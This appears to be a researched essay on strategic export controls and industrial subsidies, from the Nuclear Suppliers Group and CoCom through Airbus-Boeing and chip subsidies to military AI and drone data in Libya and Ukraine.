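France was the hardest country to recruit to the nuclear suppliers' group. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not want developing countries to see it joining a cartel. But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without it. Kissinger therefore promised that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The French said that deciding by consensus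 would produce the lowest common denominator, and the American negotiator, George Vest, agreed that this was "the nature of such activities".

The members settled their guidelines by early 1976 and published them in February 1978 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). A supplier could sell items on an agreed "trigger list" to a state without nuclear weapons only if the buyer formally promised not to make any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise. The buyer also had to guard the material against theft and accept IAEA safeguards on it. If the sale involved enrichment or reprocessing technology, safeguards had to cover any similar plant the buyer built with it. A buyer could not enrich uranium above 20% in a transferred plant without the supplier's consent. The guidelines called only for "restraint" in selling these sensitive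 plants in general. In their covering letters, the governments gave both a security reason for the guidelines and a commercial one, which was to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition".

The guidelines did not require full safeguards, meaning inspection of everything nuclear in the buyer's country, including what it had built itself or bought elsewhere. A country could therefore run an inspected French reactor beside an uninspected plant of its own. Canada pressed for full safeguards in 1975, but France objected that they would impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had chosen not to sign it, including France. The Soviet Union and three of its allies publicly supported full safeguards in 1978, so the Soviet position on this question was closer to the American one than the French position was.

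President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted full safeguards too, but it cared most about stopping reprocessing. In 1977 it launched an international study of nuclear fuel, which postponed the argument with France. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that the aim was to kick the matter "into the long grass". The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991.

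Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. Inverters have many ordinary industrial uses, so they were not on the trigger list, but certain high-frequency types can run centrifuges. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports and then approached eleven other countries one by one. It avoided raising the matter with the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Moscow would use it to draw Pakistan closer. Some governments agreed to controls, but others took years, and Pakistan kept buying in the meantime.

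The discovery in 1991 of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, changed suppliers' minds about export rules. France decided that year to join the treaty as well. In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, and agreed on a list of dual-use goods such as inverters. Most members already applied some version of the safeguards rule nationally. With France joining the treaty, no member still opposed the rule on principle, and none would lose sales to another member by applying it.

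Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one afterwards, offset by South Africa giving up its weapons. She attributes much of the slowdown to the suppliers' cartel. The timing fits, but the cartel did not meet for more than thirteen years, so it cannot explain the whole slowdown. The treaty, American pressure and changes in what governments wanted probably account for a good part of it.

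### Whether civilian aid spread weapons

Suppliers used nuclear aid, including reactor sales, to strengthen alliances, limit an adversary's influence and secure oil, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*. Fuhrmann also studied how the aid affected the spread of nuclear weapons, using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

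*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that aid creates a body of experts and makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders when they later feel threatened. India had its reactor for years before China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave it a strong reason to want a bomb.

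Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign reactor deals. Matthew Kroenig, one of the scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), argues in his own work that the dangerous exports are the sensitive ones, such as reprocessing plants and bomb designs. If he is right, suppliers can sell ordinary reactors with much less worry.

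Nicholas Miller made a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). An energy programme adds technical capacity, but it also attracts scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions. South Korea supports Miller's argument, because the United States and Canada could threaten its reactor programme. India fits Fuhrmann's argument better, since by 1974 it could make plutonium without much further help, and another supplier was willing to replace Canada when it ended its aid. Aid seems to restrain a buyer only while the buyer still needs it and the suppliers act together.

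### How CoCom's lists and vetoes worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, coordinated the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and China. The United States and several West European governments agreed to set it up in November 1949. By the mid-1950s it included Japan and every member of NATO except Iceland. It had no founding treaty, met in private in Paris and left enforcement to each government.

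Members kept one list for weapons, another for nuclear goods and a third for industrial goods with military uses, including computers, electronics and machine tools. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. A government that wanted to let a firm sell the more sensitive items on it to the bloc had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, which made them slow. Members failed to agree on new limits for computers between 1976 and 1984, while computers went from specialist equipment to something people bought for their homes.

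Suppliers give up more under an embargo than under safeguards. In the invented example, suppliers who all insisted on inspections still shared the market and got 5 each, but under an embargo nobody sells and each gets nothing. Cheating therefore gains a supplier 6, compared with 1 under safeguards. If everyone sells, each gets 5 from sales minus 4 in harm, which leaves 1 and is better than nothing. An ally that puts the harm at 4 would therefore prefer no embargo, and an ally that puts it at 20 will think the first one reckless. Western Europe and Japan generally had more trade with the bloc to lose than the United States did, and they worried less about the harm from selling it goods.

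The disagreement became public in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia. The American order covered foreign subsidiaries of US companies and foreign firms using American designs. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany refused to comply, and several of them ordered their firms to honour the contracts. They pointed out that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union grain. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

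### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

Some firms lied about what they were exporting. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape ship propellers by moving along nine axes at once. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computerised controllers. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so the sellers told their governments that the equipment was for much simpler machines. The sale was worth about $17 million.

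Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with further evidence. Two senior Toshiba executives resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about 2 million yen, a tiny fraction of the sale price.

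American officials said that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. They may have helped, but quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had also helped the Soviets learn how easily the US Navy was following them. Norwegian investigators found that firms in other allied countries had sold the Soviet Union restricted machine tools as well. American sanctions probably changed behaviour more than CoCom's own procedures did, since Japan and Norway both tightened their export laws once their companies stood to lose American customers.

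### Soviet copying and the Farewell documents

Soviet computer designers were among the best in Europe in the early 1950s. By the mid-1960s, Soviet factories were making many kinds of incompatible computers that could share little software. In 1967 the leadership chose to build a single family of computers compatible with the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. Compatible computers could run the huge stock of programs written for IBM's machines. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading designer, opposed the plan, and some of his colleagues preferred a partnership with the British company ICL.

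The first of the new computers appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/370. If computer performance for a given price doubles every two years, a copy that arrives eight years after the original offers a sixteenth of the performance that the original's maker then sells for the same price. Copying faster would shrink that gap but could not close it, because copying can't start until the original exists.

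Chips were harder to copy than computers. Soviet officials in the 1960s ordered engineers to reproduce American integrated circuits exactly, as the historian Chris Miller describes in *Chip War* (2022). Engineers could work out a chip's layout under a microscope, but making millions of working chips took very pure materials, precise machinery and a great deal of practical experience, none of which they could get from a stolen chip.

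The Soviet Union also obtained whole computers through front companies. In November 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer that a dealer had routed through South Africa. The VAX's makers expected copying, and they etched a message in poor Russian on one of its later chips for anyone who examined it under a microscope: "VAX – when you care enough to steal the very best".

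Western governments learned how organised this effort was from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that collected foreign technology. French intelligence code-named him Farewell, and from early 1981 he passed it thousands of pages of documents. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about them that July. The documents described a yearly cycle in which Soviet ministries listed what they wanted, a central commission ranked the requests and assigned them to the intelligence services, and the ministries later reported how much each item had saved them. The documents also identified more than 200 officers collecting technology abroad. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. The Soviets had by then imprisoned Vetrov for killing a man, and they later executed him for treason.

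According to a public American report of 1985, based partly on such documents, Western technology was helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Soviet officials estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved their designers about five years. These figures deserve some scepticism, because the ministries had reason to flatter the agencies that supplied them with the technology, and the US government published the report while arguing for tighter controls.

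The most famous story about Farewell is that the CIA used the shopping list for sabotage. Gus Weiss, a White House official who proposed feeding the Soviets faulty goods, wrote in 1996 that defective chips and turbines had reached Soviet users. In the 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*, Thomas Reed, another former official, added that doctored software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No Soviet record or press report from the time has confirmed the explosion. A retired KGB officer who had served in the region remembered only a smaller one that year, which he blamed on bad construction. It is plausible that the CIA planted faulty goods, but Reed's account is almost the only evidence for the enormous explosion.

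### What slowed Soviet computing

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions. The embargo contributed to this gap, mainly by making it hard to buy in quantity. Smugglers could deliver a single computer for engineers to take apart, but they could not equip a whole chip industry with matching machinery or provide the spare parts and manufacturer's technicians needed to keep a production line running.

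Much of the lag had domestic causes, however. Planners rewarded factories for the number of machines they shipped, so the factories neglected software and repairs. Customers could not switch to a better supplier. The state restricted even photocopiers and was slow to make computers available to individuals. These problems would have existed without CoCom, and they also limited what the Soviets could do with the technology they stole.

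Copying IBM computers worked well at first. Within a few years, it gave the Soviet bloc a common standard and a large library of programs, which its own designers might not have managed. But it moved engineers from designing computers to working out how foreign ones functioned, and it left IBM to decide what Soviet industry would build next. Western export controls had unintentionally encouraged this dependence. If Soviet users could have bought IBM computers freely, Soviet factories would have had less reason to copy them, though perhaps also less reason to make computers at all.

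Export controls also hurt Western economies. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and eliminated 188,000 jobs in 1985. It recommended shorter control lists that allies would enforce.

### When competing suppliers agreed

The nuclear suppliers agreed on minimum export standards because each expected to be worse off in a world with more nuclear-armed states. The United States and the Soviet Union shared this expectation, and they kept cooperating against proliferation even in the early 1980s, when they agreed on little else. Gheorghe argues that intense rivalry between great powers makes such cooperation less likely, and the 1950s support this. The early 1980s suggest that an existing arrangement can survive hostility that might have kept the same governments from creating it.

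The suppliers who wrote the rules also gave up little. They could keep selling reactors, while the buyers had to accept inspections. Stewart found that Britain's aims in 1975 included protecting its status as a nuclear-armed state and not burdening its nuclear industry. No member of the group had to open a weapons plant to inspectors or give up an existing contract. This made agreement possible among rivals, but also gave countries such as India grounds to call the system unfair and stay outside it.

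The export controls could work only if every important seller joined, which is why France was able to get so much in return for joining. A single holdout offering looser terms would have taken the other sellers' customers and given those sellers a reason to leave. The United States now faces the same problem when it asks allies to withhold chipmaking equipment from China.

Both advances followed failures, in 1974 and 1991, that no government could ignore. Pakistan's purchases did not prompt a similar advance, although British officials knew about them for years. The evidence was secret and ambiguous, and from 1980 the United States relied on Pakistan as its route into the war in Afghanistan.

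CoCom's members were united by a shared adversary rather than by a danger that the adversary also feared. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and does not let any government veto another's sales.

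## Subsidy contests from aircraft to AI chips, 1970–2026

A government can also gain on a rival by subsidizing its own firms to make what the rival makes. Subsidies are the most common tool of industrial policy, which is support or protection aimed at particular firms or industries. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) report that governments introduced 2.5 times as many industrial policy measures in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic.

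### How a subsidy can take a market

In the early 1980s the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a subsidy could enrich one country at another's expense. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, reduced their argument to an example in which only Boeing, in America, and Airbus, in Europe, can build a 150-seat aircraft. All the customers live elsewhere, so America and Europe can gain only from their firms' profits. A firm that builds alone earns 100, but if both build, each loses 5. Boeing has a head start, so it builds and Airbus stays out.

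Now Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would earn 5 even with Boeing in the market, so it will build. Boeing would lose 5 if it also built, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers paid 10, so Europe gains 100 and America loses the 100 it would have had. Europe has to make the promise before Boeing commits itself to building, because otherwise it pays 10 for Airbus to earn a profit of 5.

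Suppose America promises Boeing 10 as well. Each firm now earns 5 even if its rival builds, so both build. But each government has paid 10, so each country is 5 worse off than if it had no aircraft industry. Of the 20 that taxpayers spend in total, shareholders get 10, and the other 10 covers the firms' losses from sharing a market with room for only one. Airlines and passengers would probably gain from lower prices, but the example doesn't include them.

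With these numbers, America should not match a European promise it believes, because it would lose 5 by matching and nothing by giving up. If both governments pay, at least one has misjudged the other's resolve.

Matching makes more sense in the original model, from Brander and Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1984), where the firms choose how much to produce rather than whether to produce at all. Suppose two firms in different countries sell the same product to a third country. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 130 minus the firms' total output. Without subsidies, each firm sells 40 units at a price of 50 and makes a profit of 1,600.

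If one government pays its firm 30 per unit, the firm expands to 60 units, its rival cuts back to 30, and the price falls to 40. The first country earns 1,800 after deducting the cost of the subsidy, while the second country's earnings fall to 900. But if each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay 24 per unit, the price falls to 34, and each country earns only 1,152. A country that stopped paying alone would see its earnings fall to 1,024. Both countries would earn more if neither paid, though their customers would face a higher price.

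Krugman gave several reasons to doubt that real governments could use the theory well. Governments don't know the payoffs, and the right policy can flip from a subsidy to a tax if firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities. New firms may enter and compete the profits away. A subsidised industry also draws engineers and capital from other industries, and the money may go to the firms that lobby best. Krugman concluded that free trade was a good rule of thumb, partly because governments can easily tell whether someone has broken it.

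### Airbus, Boeing and a truce with a red line

France and West Germany launched Airbus in 1970, and Britain and Spain later joined them in financing it. They supported it mainly through launch aid, a loan for developing a new aircraft that Airbus repaid through a levy on each one it sold. If the aircraft sold badly, the government lost money. Boeing's government support included research contracts from NASA and the Defense Department and tax breaks from Washington State.

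Boeing kept making airliners, unlike in Krugman's example, but the weaker American firms gave up. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. A 1992 agreement capped launch aid at a third of an aircraft's development cost and also limited indirect support. In October 2004, after Airbus had overtaken Boeing in deliveries, the United States withdrew from the agreement and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union filed its own case the same day.

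The WTO found that both the United States and the EU had broken its rules. In 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, which the US Trade Representative's office called by far the largest award in WTO history. A year later it allowed the EU to do the same to about $4 billion of American goods, as Raja (2020) reported in *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*. By then, tariffs from the aircraft dispute were already hurting wine, cheese and whisky makers.

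The two sides suspended these tariffs for five years in June 2021. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative Ambassador Katherine Tai* (2021) describes the American condition that the United States could restore the tariffs if European support for Airbus crossed "a red line", an openly stated but vague threshold. The parties also agreed to work together against unfair practices elsewhere, meaning mainly China, whose state-owned planemaker COMAC was developing a competing airliner. Having a common rival seems to have made the truce easier.

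The truce was due to expire on 6 July 2026, and both sides agreed to extend it indefinitely. On 29 June, four days after the EU adopted the extension, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus, the largest corporate loan in its history. The Business Times' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* reports that Boeing asked the US government to demand a full account of the terms. The EIB called it a normal, interest-bearing loan, and Airbus said the terms were "completely at market level".

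If that is true, the loan contains little or no subsidy. If the rate is below what a commercial bank would charge, each percentage point of difference saves Airbus up to €30 million a year. The United States doesn't know which is the case because it hasn't seen the terms. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said on 26 October that the EU had still supplied no details and that the loan might violate the truce. According to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), an EU spokesperson replied that Brussels remained "fully committed" to the 2021 deal. The dispute was still open in mid-November, when Deutsche Welle's *US challenges Airbus €3 billion EIB financing* (2026) reported on it.

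The loan had the effect of a probe, whether or not anyone meant it as one. It may also be costly. Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, reports that the wider US–EU trade deal could unravel, which might raise American tariffs to 30% and trigger European retaliation against more than $100 billion of American goods. Marc Busch, a trade scholar quoted in the article, sees no way that Europe backs down, since Airbus provides 135,000 European jobs.

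### Japan's memory chips and the American reply

Between 1976 and 1980, Japan's government and five electronics firms ran a joint research programme on advanced chips. It cost roughly ¥70 billion. The government provided about 40% of this as loans that firms had to repay only out of profits. By 1986, Japanese firms had more than three quarters of world sales of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Intel had stopped making DRAM in 1985.

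The research programme may have mattered less than Japan's home market, where customers bought few foreign chips. Richard Baldwin and Krugman later simulated competition in one early generation of memory chips and found that Japanese firms could not have become successful exporters without this protected market, because they needed its volume to learn to make chips cheaply. But they also found that protection left Japan worse off overall, since its own buyers paid more.

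In September 1986 Japan agreed to stop its firms from selling chips below cost. A secret side letter recorded an American expectation that foreign firms would win 20% of the Japanese market within five years, about double their share at the time. When Washington decided that Japan was not complying, it put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987. Foreign firms reached the 20% share in late 1992.

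The agreement pushed up memory prices, which hurt American computer makers and gave Japanese chipmakers large profits. It also helped South Korea's Samsung, which had entered the business in the early 1980s and by the early 1990s was the world's largest DRAM maker. This is the problem of entry that Krugman had warned about, with a firm from a third country taking much of the market that two governments had fought over.

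The United States also paid for research. From 1987, the Defense Department gave about $100 million a year to Sematech, a consortium of fourteen American firms that matched the money. American chipmakers regained the largest share of world sales in 1993, but much of that recovery came from microprocessors, where Intel already led. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that Sematech reduced its members' total spending on research by about 9%. This suggests that the firms were avoiding duplicated work and might have paid for the consortium themselves. Sematech stopped taking federal money in 1996.

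### What changes when the aim is security

A government may want a domestic chip industry even if the industry never makes a profit, because a rival could cut off foreign supplies in a crisis. Suppose each government in Krugman's example values having its own builder at 20, on top of any profit. If both subsidize, each gets −5 + 20 = 15, compared with 0 if it leaves production to the other. At any value above 5, each government does better by matching the other's subsidy than by backing down, however clearly the other has committed itself.

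Security concerns also change how a government sees cheap imports. In ordinary trade, a country that buys chips subsidised by a rival gets a discount at the rival's expense. A government worried about being cut off sees the same discount as a growing dependence. These concerns make a truce like the one over aircraft harder to write, because it rests on both sides lending to their firms on market terms, which a government that wants chips made at home at any price has already rejected.

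Governments have increasingly aimed subsidies at strategic sectors, meaning advanced technology and goods with both civilian and military uses. In *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, Martín Espejo (2026) studied a database of industrial policy measures by China, the European Union and the United States. About a third of American subsidy measures went to strategic sectors in 2009–2016, rising to about three quarters by 2020–2022. In China, the share was already above four fifths in 2009–2016.

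### What governments have paid for chips and AI

Headline sums for these programmes are hard to compare because grants, loans and share purchases contain different amounts of subsidy. A $100 grant is a $100 subsidy. A ten-year loan of $100 at 3% interest, when the market rate is 6%, saves the borrower $3 a year, worth about $22 today. A state that buys shares at the market price may give the firm no subsidy, or a large one if it accepts poor returns for years.

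| Programme | Form | Sum | What the sum counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act, manufacturing (2022) | Grants, some later exchanged for shares | $39 billion | Money provided by Congress |
| US CHIPS Act, lending (2022) | Loans and guarantees | Up to $75 billion | Legal ceiling on lending |
| US chip tax credit (2022) | Tax relief | About $24 billion | First official forecast; the credit has no cap |
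| China's national chip funds (2014, 2019, 2024) | Equity | About $22 billion, $29 billion and $47 billion | Registered capital |
| Chinese AI data centres (since 2021) | Mixed | Over $100 billion | State funding found in public tenders |
| European Chips Act (2023) | Mostly national grants | €43 billion | Target for public and private money together |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi (2024) | Equity | $100 billion | Target for assets under management |

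China's funds look larger than the American grants, but they hold shares and may get some of their money back. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tried to correct for this in a 2019 study of 21 large chip firms. It put total government support for two Chinese firms, SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, at more than 30% of revenue, much of it equity that earned less than a private investor would have demanded. The funds have also had trouble spending their money well, and in 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run them.

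The third fund, set up in May 2024, has ¥344 billion, slightly more than the first two combined. In early 2025 it helped set up a separate ¥60 billion fund for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that local governments had also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to do the same work. At half price, a data centre using them would still pay 25% to 35% less for power than one using H20s at the full rate.

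That same month, Reuters reported that China had ordered data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case. The order costs the treasury nothing directly, but it guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by restricting data centres that might have preferred Nvidia. Japan's memory makers had a similar advantage in their home market. American export controls limit the equipment Chinese chipmakers can buy, though, and guaranteed demand does not help much if they can't make enough chips to meet it.

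The US CHIPS Act provides grants for chip factories. It also lets officials use up to $6 billion of the grant money to cover the expected cost of up to $75 billion in loans, which implies a subsidy of about 8 cents per dollar lent. A companion tax credit originally covered 25% of the investment, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of support that the company had been awarded but had not yet received. The government paid $20.47 a share, and by late January 2026 the shares were trading at more than twice that. The government therefore had a large paper profit, but it also now has a financial interest in one of the firms it regulates. In January 2026 it agreed in outline to a similar deal with USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, under which it would provide about $277 million in grants and a $1.3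 billion loan from CHIPS Act money in return for shares.

American states subsidise data centres more quietly, mostly through tax exemptions. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Private spending is much larger. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, more than six times the combined capital of China's three chip funds.

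European governments have promised large grants with mixed results. Germany offered Intel €9.9 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. A €5 billion grant is helping Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and three European partners build a plant in Dresden. The EU wants 20% of world chip production by value by 2030, but its auditors expect less than 12%. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion in public and private money for up to five very large AI data centres.

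Gulf governments mostly buy shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and in American data centres, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company founded in 2025 to build data centres and AI models. These governments are using oil money to enter an industry that others lead, so their investments subsidise American firms as well as their own. Global Trade Alert, a group that tracks trade policy, argues more generally that multi-year programmes can lock in spending, but that a lasting advantage takes far more than money.

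### Whether one subsidy provokes another

*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) measured how often China, the European Union or the United States subsidised a product within a year of one of the others doing so. The average for 2021–2023 was 73.8%, and it ranged from 55% to 93% depending on which subsidised first and which followed.

A government that subsidises often could produce a figure like this by chance, without responding to its rivals. If it subsidised a given product at random, 1.34 times a year on average, the chance of at least one subsidy in any twelve months would be 1 − e^(−1.34), or about 74%. That rate of subsidy is plausible for frequently subsidised products, since one programme can cover many products.

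However, random timing doesn't fit the rest of the data. Averaged over the same pairs, about 63% of subsidies had a follow-up within six months and just over 80% within two years. If follow-ups arrived at random at a steady rate, 63% within six months would imply 98% within two years. The follow-ups cluster soon after the first subsidy. Retaliation would explain this, but so would a shock that hit both governments at once, or governments constantly subsidising some products and ignoring others.

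The growth in follow-ups since the 2010s is similarly ambiguous. Martín Espejo found that in 2009–2016, between a third and two thirds of subsidies followed a rival's within a year, and that the rate frequently exceeded 60–80% after 2020. But the number of industrial policy measures also rose, from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to about 1,900 in 2022–2024. If governments had acted at random, that increase would have raised a follow-up rate of 50% to about 70%, which would account for much of the change without any retaliation.

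*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) used regressions to control for some other influences, such as a country's existing strength in a product. Before 2020, governments were less likely to support a product that other countries supported. Afterwards they were more likely to, especially when they cited security or resilient supply chains. This is better evidence of rivalry than the raw counts, but a correlation can't fully separate rivalry from the worries that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave many governments at the same time.

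Import duties are a much less common response, but they are easier to trace to a rival's subsidy because officials must identify the subsidy before imposing an anti-subsidy duty. Global Trade Alert found that the EU opened trade-defence cases against only 8% of Chinese subsidies within six months. *Industrial policy and retaliatory protection under the WTO*, a 2026 study of Chinese firms, found that a small increase in a firm's subsidy barely changed its chance of facing a foreign duty, but that the few very heavily subsidised firms faced much steeper duties. According to ProMarket, such duties cancelled about a quarter of what subsidies added to firms' revenue growth.

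The chip programmes also seem to have had several causes. American lawmakers wrote the CHIPS Act with China openly in mind, but they passed it after a shortage that had stopped car factories. The European Commission proposed its own act in February 2022, six months before the American one became law, although Congress had been debating its version since 2020. China's third fund came after the American export controls of October 2022 and looks more like a response to them than to any subsidy. Retaliation probably explains some of the spending, but governments that feared shortages or foreign control would have spent a great deal anyway.

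### The conditions attached to the money

None of the large programmes described here makes payment conditional on testing AI models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. European projects must obey the EU's AI Act, but the Act also applies to companies that receive no subsidies. The closest thing to an exception was a January 2025 order by President Joe Biden that offered federal land for AI data centres and required developers to help evaluate the national security risks of models built there. President Trump revoked it that July, before any such data centre had opened.

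Governments have attached other strict conditions to subsidies. Firms that took CHIPS Act grants agreed not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and those seeking more than $150 million had to plan childcare for their workers. Chinese data centres must buy Chinese chips. Large companies evidently accept demanding terms for enough money, so governments could probably attach safety rules too. But most of the grants go to chipmakers, which don't train frontier models. The companies that do could refuse a subsidy if they disliked its terms, since most of their money comes from investors and customers.

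## Military AI in wars fought by partners and proxies, 2020–2026

Governments and companies find out whether an AI system works in combat when it is used in a war, often another country's. They may supply a system, supply the data or computing it needs, or study the results to improve their own weapons.

Unlike the Soviet Union, which concealed its pilots' role in the Korean War, suppliers of military AI often want people to know about their involvement. A weapon with a combat record is easier to sell, which also gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate.

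### The drones in Libya

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Turkey had armed the government, and Russia and the United Arab Emirates were among Haftar's backers. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down" Haftar's convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes, and said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Rešlová) reprints the passage.

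The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that any drone had killed someone without human supervision, although some headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. The panel's sentence grouped the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted drones, and artillery was also firing on Haftar's forces in the same offensive. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher quoted in Rešlová's case study, noted that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is operating autonomously or under remote control.

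The panel was more definite about Turkey, calling its technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. That technology also included piloted drones, guided rockets and jammers, so his defeat is weak evidence for the value of autonomy.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Russia has been fighting Ukraine directly since invading it in February 2022. Ukraine is defending its own territory and its backers arm it openly, so calling it a Western proxy would be misleading. But those backers have used the war to try out AI. Palantir, an American data company, supplied software that combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, this helped Ukraine locate Russian troops for long-range strikes when it retook Kherson. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the US military first deployed Maven, its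 own Palantir-built targeting system, in 2022 to support Ukraine.

Ukraine has since become a supplier too. Its drones have recorded millions of hours of combat, and training AI models to recognise tanks and soldiers from above requires footage like this. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that Ukrainian companies also got a secure "Dataroom" that month, built with Palantir, for training and testing their algorithms.

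On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform of labelled battlefield images. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites Ukrainian figures that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. These figures come from a government seeking partners and leave out false alarms. A system that finds 70% of tanks could be worse than one that finds 50% if it also mistakes many more tractors for tanks.

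Up to 12 British defence companies may train models on about five million frames of combat footage, but only inside Ukraine's system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). This arrangement protects secrets and lets Ukraine cut off access. Old footage also loses value as weapons change, so partners will need Ukraine to keep supplying more. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data in its own forces for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

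### Drones that choose their own targets

When AI guides a drone in Ukraine, a pilot has usually chosen the target and the software steers only the last stretch. Both sides have also tested drones that select their own targets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), *New Scientist* reported in June 2026 on a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian industry figure, told the magazine that the casualties were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the strikes, according to SOFX, so the case depends heavily on his account.

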